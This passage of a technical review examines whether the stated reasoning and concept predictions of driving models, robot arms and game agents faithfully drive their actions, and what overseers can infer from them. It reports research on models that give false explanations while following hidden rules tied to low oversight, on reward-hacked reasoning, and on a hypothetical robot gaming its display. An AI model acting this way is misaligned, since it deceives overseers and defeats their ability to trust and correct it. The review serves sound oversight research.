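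Replacing the text reversed the order of the two models again. Nguyen and colleagues took a text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. The inserted text shortened the path planned for the next three seconds in 81.9 percent of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it in 81.4 percent of steps, by 0.43 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it in 90.4 percent of steps, by 0.85 metres. ORION's text therefore influences its driving, but not through what the words mean to a reader.

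Alpamayo-1.5's planned path changed in the direction a reader of its text would expect. On the empty road, a text about a pedestrian ahead shortened the path planned for the next two seconds by 0.35 metres, and a text about a stopped car shortened it by 0.39 metres. A text in favour of accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. After 5.9 seconds of driving with the stopped-car text, the model was 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been.

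In another test, Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly inserted the false statement that the road was clear while an obstacle stood ahead. Alpamayo-1.5 always stopped without the statement, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane. The statement seems to have less influence when the visual evidence against it is stronger. NVIDIA trained the model on real footage, so it may interpret simulated images less well and rely more on its text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore regard these effect sizes as upper bounds.

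Alpamayo-R1's responses were three to five times weaker than those of its successor, Alpamayo-1.5, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the successor's extra reinforcement learning. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that rewarding agreement between reasoning and action, among other things, raised the measured consistency between the two by 37 percent. This explanation for the difference between the models is uncertain because the sources disagree about how the released versions differ. Manalu and colleagues write that only the last stage of training differs, while Nguyen and colleagues write that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data.

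Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report a result that conflicts with these in *CausalDriveBench*. They gave Alpamayo-1.5 five texts that called for different actions, including an emergency stop and turns in both directions. The trajectory didn't change, even when they hid the images and the motion history. They tested only one scene, in which the car was accelerating through a green light. The result with hidden inputs is surprising, because the model had no other information about the scene. This may be because the new text never reached the action expert, which reads the cache and not the words. Nguyen and colleagues recomputed the cache after each replacement.

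Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, found an effect with texts much closer to the model's own. They trained a separate network to estimate, while Alpamayo-1.5 was still writing its reasoning, whether that reasoning would be correct. When the estimate was low, the method favoured next words that raised it. The driving model's weights stayed the same, so any difference in driving had to come from the changed text. The share of texts that another AI model judged correct rose from 75.9 to 90.0 percent.

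Over 888 simulated drives, the collision rate fell only from 16.2 to 15.3 percent, which could be chance. On the 300 drives where the unmodified model had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path, the rate fell from 15.3 to 10.7 percent. Any second attempt tends to look better on drives chosen because the first went badly. That probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the collision rate on the same drives stayed at 15.3 percent when Karnik and colleagues instead let the model write four texts and used the best one.

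### Robot arms

Karnik and colleagues applied the same correction to DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm in simulation and writes new reasoning before every ten movements. With the correction, 90.2 percent of its statements about whether the robot was holding something were correct, up from 69.3 percent. Over 1,509 attempts at household tasks, the success rate was 78.9 percent without the correction and 78.3 percent with it.

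They then replaced the robot's text in 100 attempts. The table's last column gives the share of edited steps where the gripper received a different command than in the original attempt.

| Text given to the robot | Tasks completed | Different gripper commands |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 86% | – |
| Correct reasoning | 89% | 19.1% |
| Opposite claims about what it is holding | 87% | 26.7% |
| Wrong objects | 87% | 25.8% |
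| Wrong spatial relations | 88% | 24.2% |
| Opposite action, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| No text | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success rate is statistically significant, although a test of this size could miss an effect of up to about ten percentage points. Changing the text changed the robot's movements, but reversing the intended action changed them no more than deleting the text did. Some of these changes may be indirect, because one different movement puts the arm in a new position that later commands have to adapt to. Karnik and colleagues report that an earlier study of the same robot model, *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), found the model's actions sensitive to which object the text named, but not to spatial terms or the order of the steps.

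DeepThinkVLA's text doesn't describe its movements well either. When the robot wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved as described in 9.0 percent of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9 percent, and moved no more than two millimetres in the rest. Many of the cases with little or no movement may be harmless, since a robot can write "grasp the bowl" while its arm is still on the way there, but this can't explain the opposite movements. After the robot wrote that it would release an object, the gripper closed in 23.7 percent of cases and opened in only 8.7 percent.

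*Do What You Say* (2025) describes a way to correct this mismatch while the robot is running. The method generates several candidate movements and selects one whose outcome fits the written plan. The plan influences the action even if the network that proposes the movements ignores it, because a different plan could lead to a different selection.

### Training a model to write consistent reasons

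Another approach is to reward a model for consistent reasoning during training. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* does this with Pinocchio, a network that checks whether the steps from image to trajectory fit together.

The paper divides the reasoning into a description of the scene z₁, a justification z₂ and a manoeuvre z₃, such as "yield" combined with "keep lane". Reasoning is faithful if each step depends only on the one before it:

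π(a, z | x) = p(z₁ | x) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

This describes a chain of text bottlenecks. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the trajectory has to turn right, whatever the images show. The definition is too strict for real driving, because "keep lane" doesn't determine a path round a bend. A driving model needs the images at the last step too, so the most we can require is that the images supply the details of the manoeuvre without changing the choice of manoeuvre.

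Checking the definition would require overwriting steps throughout training, which is impractical. The paper substitutes a consistency score, F, which is the product of five yes-or-no judgements R:

F = R(x, z₁) · R(z₁, z₂) · R(z₂, z₃) · R(z₃, a) · R(z₂, a)

Each judgement is 1 if the parts it compares fit together and 0 otherwise, so a single mismatch makes F zero. The last judgement checks the trajectory against both the justification and the manoeuvre. If it checked only the manoeuvre, a model could justify stopping, choose "keep speed" and drive on, and this judgement would still be 1.

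The paper proves that faithful reasoning always has F = 1 if the judgements are perfect. Each step comes from the previous one and must be consistent with it, so the whole chain is consistent. Consistency is therefore necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could plan its trajectory from the images alone and write text that fits it perfectly.

Even the claim of necessity assumes that each step follows correctly from the last. If a model hallucinates a pedestrian and brakes because of it, its text gives the real reason for braking, but F = 0 because the description doesn't match the images. Something like this happened to Alpamayo-1.5 in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. On one empty road, it wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there and got stuck in all four runs. When the researchers inserted text in favour of accelerating, it finished the route every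 time. The model's original text therefore probably gave the real reason the car had stopped, even though it misdescribed the road.

To train Pinocchio, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro label pairs of steps as consistent or inconsistent. On a sample of 100 texts, its labels matched the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the pair. Pinocchio's own accuracy on held-out labels was 87 percent, averaged equally over consistent and inconsistent pairs. The reward for the driving model is then

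−ADE(a, a\*) + Σ log c(u, v)

plus a term for following the required format. ADE is the average distance between the planned path a and the human driver's path a\*, and c(u, v) is Pinocchio's estimate of the probability that two parts fit together. A pair rated 0.9 costs the model 0.11 and a pair rated 0.1 costs it 2.3, so one clear contradiction outweighs many small doubts.

The researchers trained versions of one driving model on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested them on about 20,000 from Germany. They used Gemini to judge the consistency.

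| Reward during reinforcement learning | Path error | All five pairs consistent | Justification fits trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Agreement with expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio's reward produced the most consistent reasoning, but path error was about 4 percent higher than when only path accuracy was rewarded. The gain in consistency may be somewhat inflated, because the same model supplied Pinocchio's labels and graded the results. Pinocchio's reward did worse than rewarding agreement with expert reasoning on whether the description fitted the images, at 69.2 percent compared with 76.9. Pinocchio judged the match between description and images less accurately than it judged most other pairs.

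Another version received a reward based on swapping in different reasoning, which is closer to the causal definition. Its consistency was only 43.9 percent, but this doesn't show whether its trajectories came to depend more on the text, because F measures only agreement.

The paper also tested how the models respond to rare dangers. The researchers used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes, and Gemini judged whether the reasoning and the trajectory were each appropriate to the hazard.

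| Model | Reasoning responds | Trajectory responds | Both respond, and the reasoning accounts for the trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained for path accuracy | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The paper describes the result in the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo-1.5, but the percentages correspond to five scenes compared with three. The other two columns are more informative. For the model trained with Pinocchio, the trajectory responded in 21 scenes and the reasoning in only 12, so in at least nine scenes the car appeared to react to a hazard that its reasoning did not address.

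## What an overseer can conclude from built-in predictions

In the scenes where a car reacted to a hazard that its reasoning did not address, the driving may have been fine, but an overseer could not have used the text to understand it. How much that matters depends on how the overseer wants to use the predictions.

An overseer may want to notice a problem, to correct a wrong prediction, or to approve an action because its stated basis looks sound. Noticing a problem requires the least. The predictions only have to raise a justified suspicion now and then, because the overseer can check it in other ways and a false alarm wastes little more than time. Correction requires causal faithfulness, and the policy must also respond sensibly to the new value alongside its other inputs. Approval requires the most, because it assumes that nothing important outside the predictions influenced the action.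 An operator who sees "obstacle: no" on the corridor robot's display has grounds to approve driving on, but not to approve the speed.

### A Pong agent that followed the wrong object

The best case for built-in predictions comes from the game-playing agents in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, called SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents). They choose each action through two readable stages:

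screen → objects → relations → action

An object detector lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position, size and colour. Human-written formulas then compute relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects. The policy receives only these values. The designers train it as a small neural network, then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In one Skiing scene, the tree steered right because the horizontal distance from the player to the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

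In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The tree showed that the agent chose its moves from the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's program makes the opponent follow the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be a more reliable guide.

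To check this reading of the tree, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play, and so did the scores of ordinary deep agents that learn from the images. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output, had marked both paddles and the ball as relevant for the deep agents, so someone relying on those maps would have seen nothing wrong.

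The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent without it. This agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible. For the agents labelled "guided" in the table, people removed concepts and, in some games, added rewards. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Game | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Deep agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
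| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |

In Pong, the repair did not reduce the agent's performance. The flawed agent had already beaten the human score, so its results did not reveal the flaw. The comparison with deep agents is less clear. The guided agent did worse than the deep one in Boxing, and on an older version of the environment the deep agent scored 13,297 in Kangaroo. Guidance can also teach the agent unwanted behavior. In Skiing, the researchers first rewarded the agent according to its distance from the next two flags, and it learned to stop between them, so they had to add a reward for speed.

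The object positions in Pong were all correct, so they alone would not have revealed the problem. Finding it required a policy simple enough for people to read, and then a modified game to test their interpretation. The positions came from the game's memory, not from a learned detector. A detector that works from images might learn to estimate a flickering ball's position from the opponent's paddle. The flaw would then be in the "ball" prediction, and taking the opponent off the list wouldn't remove it.

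The researchers tested imperfect detection, with 5 percent of objects missing and typical errors of three pixels. Agents that kept a neural network as their policy learned about as well with these errors as without them in every game except Kangaroo. But the errors were random, and errors that follow the opponent would be harder to notice.

### When a right correction makes things worse

Removing a concept and retraining is work for designers. An operator who sees a wrong prediction during use can only overwrite it, and the policy may then combine the new value with a side channel that nobody can read. In June 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga argued that this can be safe if leakage is benign. His two conditions are sufficiency (the residual supplies what the concepts lack) and localisation (a correction overwrites the useful information about its concept). The equation for localisation is

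I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

The left side is the information that the overwritten part, C̄ᵢ, adds about the correct answer, Y, once you know the residual Rᵢ and the network's values for the other concepts. The right side is the information that the true concept adds about Y once you know the other true concepts.

Localisation is hard to train for directly. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that the intervention loss, which penalises errors after someone has corrected every concept, produces it as a by-product. He argues that a network that reads each concept from where corrections put it is simpler than one that keeps a second copy elsewhere. To test this, he chose 22 units near the end of an ordinary bird classifier and trained the classifier with the intervention loss, treating those units as concepts but using no concept loss. Correcting the units then improved the classifier's accuracy,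 and the units came to predict the concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

This supports his hypothesis, but it also shows that a network can learn to accept corrections through units that aren't a bottleneck.

In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues proved that corrections can still do unlimited harm when leakage very nearly meets both conditions. A variant of the corridor robot illustrates the proof. The robot has to estimate its delay. An obstacle delays it by 1 minute and a closed door by 10, and each is present half the time, independently. "Obstacle" is the only concept, and the prediction ĉ is wrong with probability p.

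The residual z doesn't hold the state of the door directly. It is 1 when exactly one of "predicted obstacle" and "door closed" is true, and 0 otherwise. The final part of the network recovers the state of the door by comparing z with the prediction:

estimate = ĉ + 10 · (ĉ ⊕ z)

Here ⊕ is exclusive or, which is 1 only if the two values differ.

Suppose there is no obstacle and the door is open, but the head predicts an obstacle. Then the residual z is 1, the network computes the door's state as open (1 ⊕ 1 = 0), and it estimates 1 minute instead of 0. If an operator corrects the prediction ĉ to 0, z is still 1, so the network computes the door's state as closed (0 ⊕ 1 = 1) and estimates 10 minutes. The operator's correction was accurate, but it raised the squared error from 1 to 100.

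On average, the squared error rises from p to 100p. If a closed door adds a delay of b minutes, the harm is (b² − 1)p, which grows without limit as b increases. Localisation holds exactly, because the prediction gives someone who has z one more bit about the delay, as much as the true concept gives by itself. Sufficiency falls short only by the entropy of the head's mistakes, which is 0.08 bits when p is 0.01 and approaches zero as the head improves.

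The two conditions describe where information is, but the harm comes from how the final part of the network combines it. Espinosa Zarlenga had made a similar point, writing that no property of the concept values alone can make a model correctable. The proof therefore rules out using the conditions as a guarantee, but his practical case relies on the intervention loss. Finding out whether trained networks contain codes like z requires experiments.

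### Correcting all of the concepts or only some

The intervention loss covers only the state in which someone has corrected every concept. The penalty that Verghese and colleagues added covers the steps on the way:

L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S))]

Here ℓ(S) is the task loss after someone corrects the set of concepts S, and i is another concept. The penalty adjusts the residual and the final part of the network but not the concept predictions, so training can't reduce the penalty by distorting those predictions.

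On artificial data with five concepts, Verghese and colleagues tested all 120 orders in which the concepts could be corrected. Without the intervention loss or the new penalty, 84 percent of the orders did harm at some stage. The intervention loss made full correction beneficial, but partial corrections could still do harm. Adding the new penalty cut the worst of that harm by up to 99.7 percent. The penalty alone was less effective at making full correction safe.

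On the bird photographs, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average task loss by 0.0198 in models trained with neither loss, and lowered it by 0.0019 in models trained with the intervention loss. Adding the new penalty then made orders with a harmful stage much less common. Models trained with either combination predicted the concepts slightly less accurately than models trained with neither.

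These figures can make the results look better or worse than they are. An order counts as harmful even if it raises the loss only slightly, and the rises were small. But each rise is an average over many photographs, which could hide serious harm to a few. The orders were also random, whereas an overseer would probably start with the predictions that look most suspicious.

People don't make most of the corrections they could. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two studies with 705 participants, who classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or photographs of sparrows as one of two species. In each study, one group could change any of the six concepts a classifier had predicted. About a third of these people never changed one.

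| Task | Wrong concepts changed | Right concepts changed | Final accuracy with a change | Final accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 22% | 9% | 82% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 33% | 5% | 88% | 79% |

People failed to correct most of the wrong concepts and made some right ones wrong. Their changes were associated with better decisions only for the sparrows, perhaps because seeing whether a bird has a striped chest is easier than judging whether an email creates time pressure. A method that is safe only after someone corrects every error would not be safe for these users.

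### Corrections on unfamiliar inputs

Operators most need to correct an agent's predictions when it meets something unfamiliar, because those predictions are then more likely to be wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that a side channel can stop corrections from working in these cases. They added specks of noise to test photographs of birds, animals and faces, then replaced the classifiers' predicted concepts with the true ones.

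After full correction, an ordinary bottleneck was as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones. Each correction sets one input of the final part to a fixed value, so with enough corrections nothing from the noisy image reaches that part. In concept embedding models, whose final part takes a vector for each concept, accuracy on the noisy photographs stayed much lower even after full correction. The correction selects the right vector, but the network computed that vector from the noisy image. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. If dust covers the corridor robot's camera, the side channel can still send a false signal about the floor after an operator corrects the obstacle report.

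One proposed minimum standard is that, after someone corrects a set of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that receives only the true values of those concepts. A model that doesn't meet this standard would do better without its side channel.

Their own design, MixCEM, weakens the side channel when the model is unsure. For each concept, it combines a vector c̄ that is the same for every input with a residual r computed from the image:

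cᵢ = c̄ᵢ + (1 − H(p̂ᵢ)) · rᵢ(x)

H(p̂ᵢ) is the entropy, in bits, of the predicted probability of the concept. None of the residual remains at a probability of 0.5, about 53 percent remains at 0.9, and about 92 percent remains at 0.99. Training also removes residuals at random and penalizes wrong answers computed from the fixed vectors alone.

With corrections, MixCEM was more accurate on noisy photographs than the other models with a side channel, by up to about 48 percent on animals with an incomplete list of concepts. It met the minimum standard in most tests, though not on CIFAR-10. Without corrections, the classifier is not robust to noise. With noise in 5 percent of the pixels, its accuracy on birds with an incomplete list fell from 74.5 to 29.7 percent, compared with 24.1 percent for a concept embedding model. People also cannot correct a concept that the noise has made unrecognizable.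 And a network can be confident and wrong on an unfamiliar input, in which case the formula lets most of the residual through.

All these results come from classifiers. When the tag-playing robots of Zabounidis and colleagues had a residual and ran on real hardware, correcting their predictions did not improve their performance. Leakage poisoning would explain that, but so would the robots' shorter list of concepts.

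### Approving an action for its stated reasons

An overseer who approves an action because of its explanation usually can't tell whether the explanation is true. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much explanations help a reader in that position. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to hidden rules, each using one to four of ten facts. Some models learned to follow each answer with a true explanation, others learned to give a false one that cited only irrelevant facts, and the rest learned to give no explanation.

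One of their scenarios concerns whether a model breaks a safety policy. In an illustration, the hidden rule depends on whether oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is high, but the false explanation cites an unauthorized user, a complex request and a low trust score. That explanation gives a reader no reason to suspect that the decision depends on how closely the model is monitored.

A separate AI system saw ten of each model's decisions and had to predict the rest. In some runs it also received the model's explanations, and in others the results of relevance patching, a method that estimates from inside the network how much each fact affected the answer.

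| What the models learned | Decisions only | With explanations | With relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| True explanations | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| No explanations | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| False explanations | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

True explanations raised accuracy by almost nine points. False ones lowered it by two points, which is within the margin of error, but they did mislead the reader: it included the irrelevant facts in the rules it inferred more often than chance would predict (21.8 percent compared with 15.2). Relevance patching helped about as much whatever the explanations were like, so it can serve as a check on them.

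The models in *Pando* give their explanations after their answers, so even the true explanations had no influence on the decisions. The true explanations were useful because training had made them match the rule. An overseer can therefore forecast an agent's decisions from reports that are only correlationally faithful, as long as the match lasts. The models with false explanations still followed their hidden rules with more than 95 percent accuracy, which shows that a network can learn to act on one rule while describing another. The rules were simple, the models were small, and the reader was an AI system, so the effects may differ in size for people overseeing agents.

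Evidence from human studies is mixed on whether seeing concepts makes people trust a model too much. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who did not correct concepts agreed with a model 81 percent of the time, although it was right only about 70 percent of the time, so they must have accepted more than a third of its wrong answers. Experts who used corrections agreed with its first answer 66 percent of the time and made more accurate decisions. But Bogani and colleagues point out that no group of experts saw the answers without the concepts, so the concepts may not have caused the excess trust.

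Their own studies did include such a group. The models they used were right on eight of every ten items.

| Task | No help | Answer only | Answer and concepts | Concepts that people could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

When the model got an email wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those who saw only the answer, so the concepts made people less likely to follow a mistake. On the sparrow photographs, people with the model's help did clearly better than unaided people only when the model classified the photograph correctly.

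Explanations seem to reduce over-reliance on an AI when they make its mistakes easy to see. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people followed fewer wrong answers when the explanation highlighted where the AI's route crossed a wall. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) found that adding an argument against the model's answer also reduced over-reliance, without a significant loss of accuracy.

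People can compare a displayed concept, such as "striped chest", with the photograph and object if it is wrong. This check doesn't protect them against a side channel, where the action depends on something the display leaves out. Every displayed concept can then be correct, and even the most careful reader will find no error.

### Rewarding predictions for looking acceptable

The concept loss described so far rewards the head for accuracy. Designers might also reward it for outputs that overseers like. Suppose the corridor robot earns extra reward whenever its display shows "obstacle: no", because alarms annoy the staff. If the head sits beside the policy, training can change the display without changing how the robot drives.

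If a strict bottleneck passes on unrounded values, the head can output 0.4 for an obstacle and 0.1 for a clear corridor. The display rounds both to "no", but the policy learns to stop at 0.4. Compared with an output of 0.9, this adds 0.81 to the concept loss for each obstacle, so training favors it whenever the extra reward exceeds 0.81λ. If the bottleneck passes on only the rounded value, a false "no" sends the robot into the obstacle, so the task reward discourages the deception.

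Evidence on this comes from language models. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) notes that when training rewards explanations that people prefer, the judge sees only the text and can't assess whether it matches how the model reached its answer. Its remedy is to tell the judge which parts of the input caused the answer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how models rewarded for each step of their reasoning can learn to write intermediate conclusions that look sound but have no connection to the final answer.

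Neither source studied concept heads in acting agents, so applying their findings to the robot example is an untested inference. Still, the example suggests training the head only on true labels and keeping overseers' approval out of its loss. An overseer who can't confirm that the head was trained this way should give more weight to tests that change something inside the network than to how reasonable the predictions look.

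### Warranted inferences

The table shows what an overseer may infer when an agent with a given layout passes a given test. Each inference holds only for situations like those in the test.

| Layout | Test passed | What the overseer may infer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Predictions match the true labels | The agent's internal state contains this information | Whether the policy uses it |
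| Any | The concepts have a high completeness score | The concepts would be enough to choose the action | Whether the policy uses them |
| Head beside the policy | Predictions agree with actions | The predictions can help to forecast actions | What drives the actions, and whether the agreement will last |
| Strict bottleneck, unrounded values | Overwriting a prediction changes the action to fit | The prediction influences the action | What else its exact value conveys |
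| Strict bottleneck, yes-or-no values | Predictions match the true labels | In these cases, the action depends only on the values of the named concepts | Whether several concepts together stand for something unnamed, and what the errors convey in other cases |
| Strict bottleneck, readable policy | Hiding an object that a rule depends on has the expected effect | The agent relies on that object | What the object detector relies on |
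| Bottleneck with a side channel | True concept values improve the action | The concepts have some influence | How much the side channel decides, and whether correcting only some concepts is safe |
| Bottleneck with a side channel | Each further correction helps or makes no difference | An operator can correct predictions one at a time | Whether corrections still work on unfamiliar inputs |
| Bottleneck with a side channel | Exchanging or switching off the side channel leaves the action unchanged | The action did not depend on the side channel | Whether it does in rare situations |
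| Written reasons before the action | Changing the stated manoeuvre changes the movement to match | The meaning of the text influences the movement | How much comes directly from the images and other inputs |
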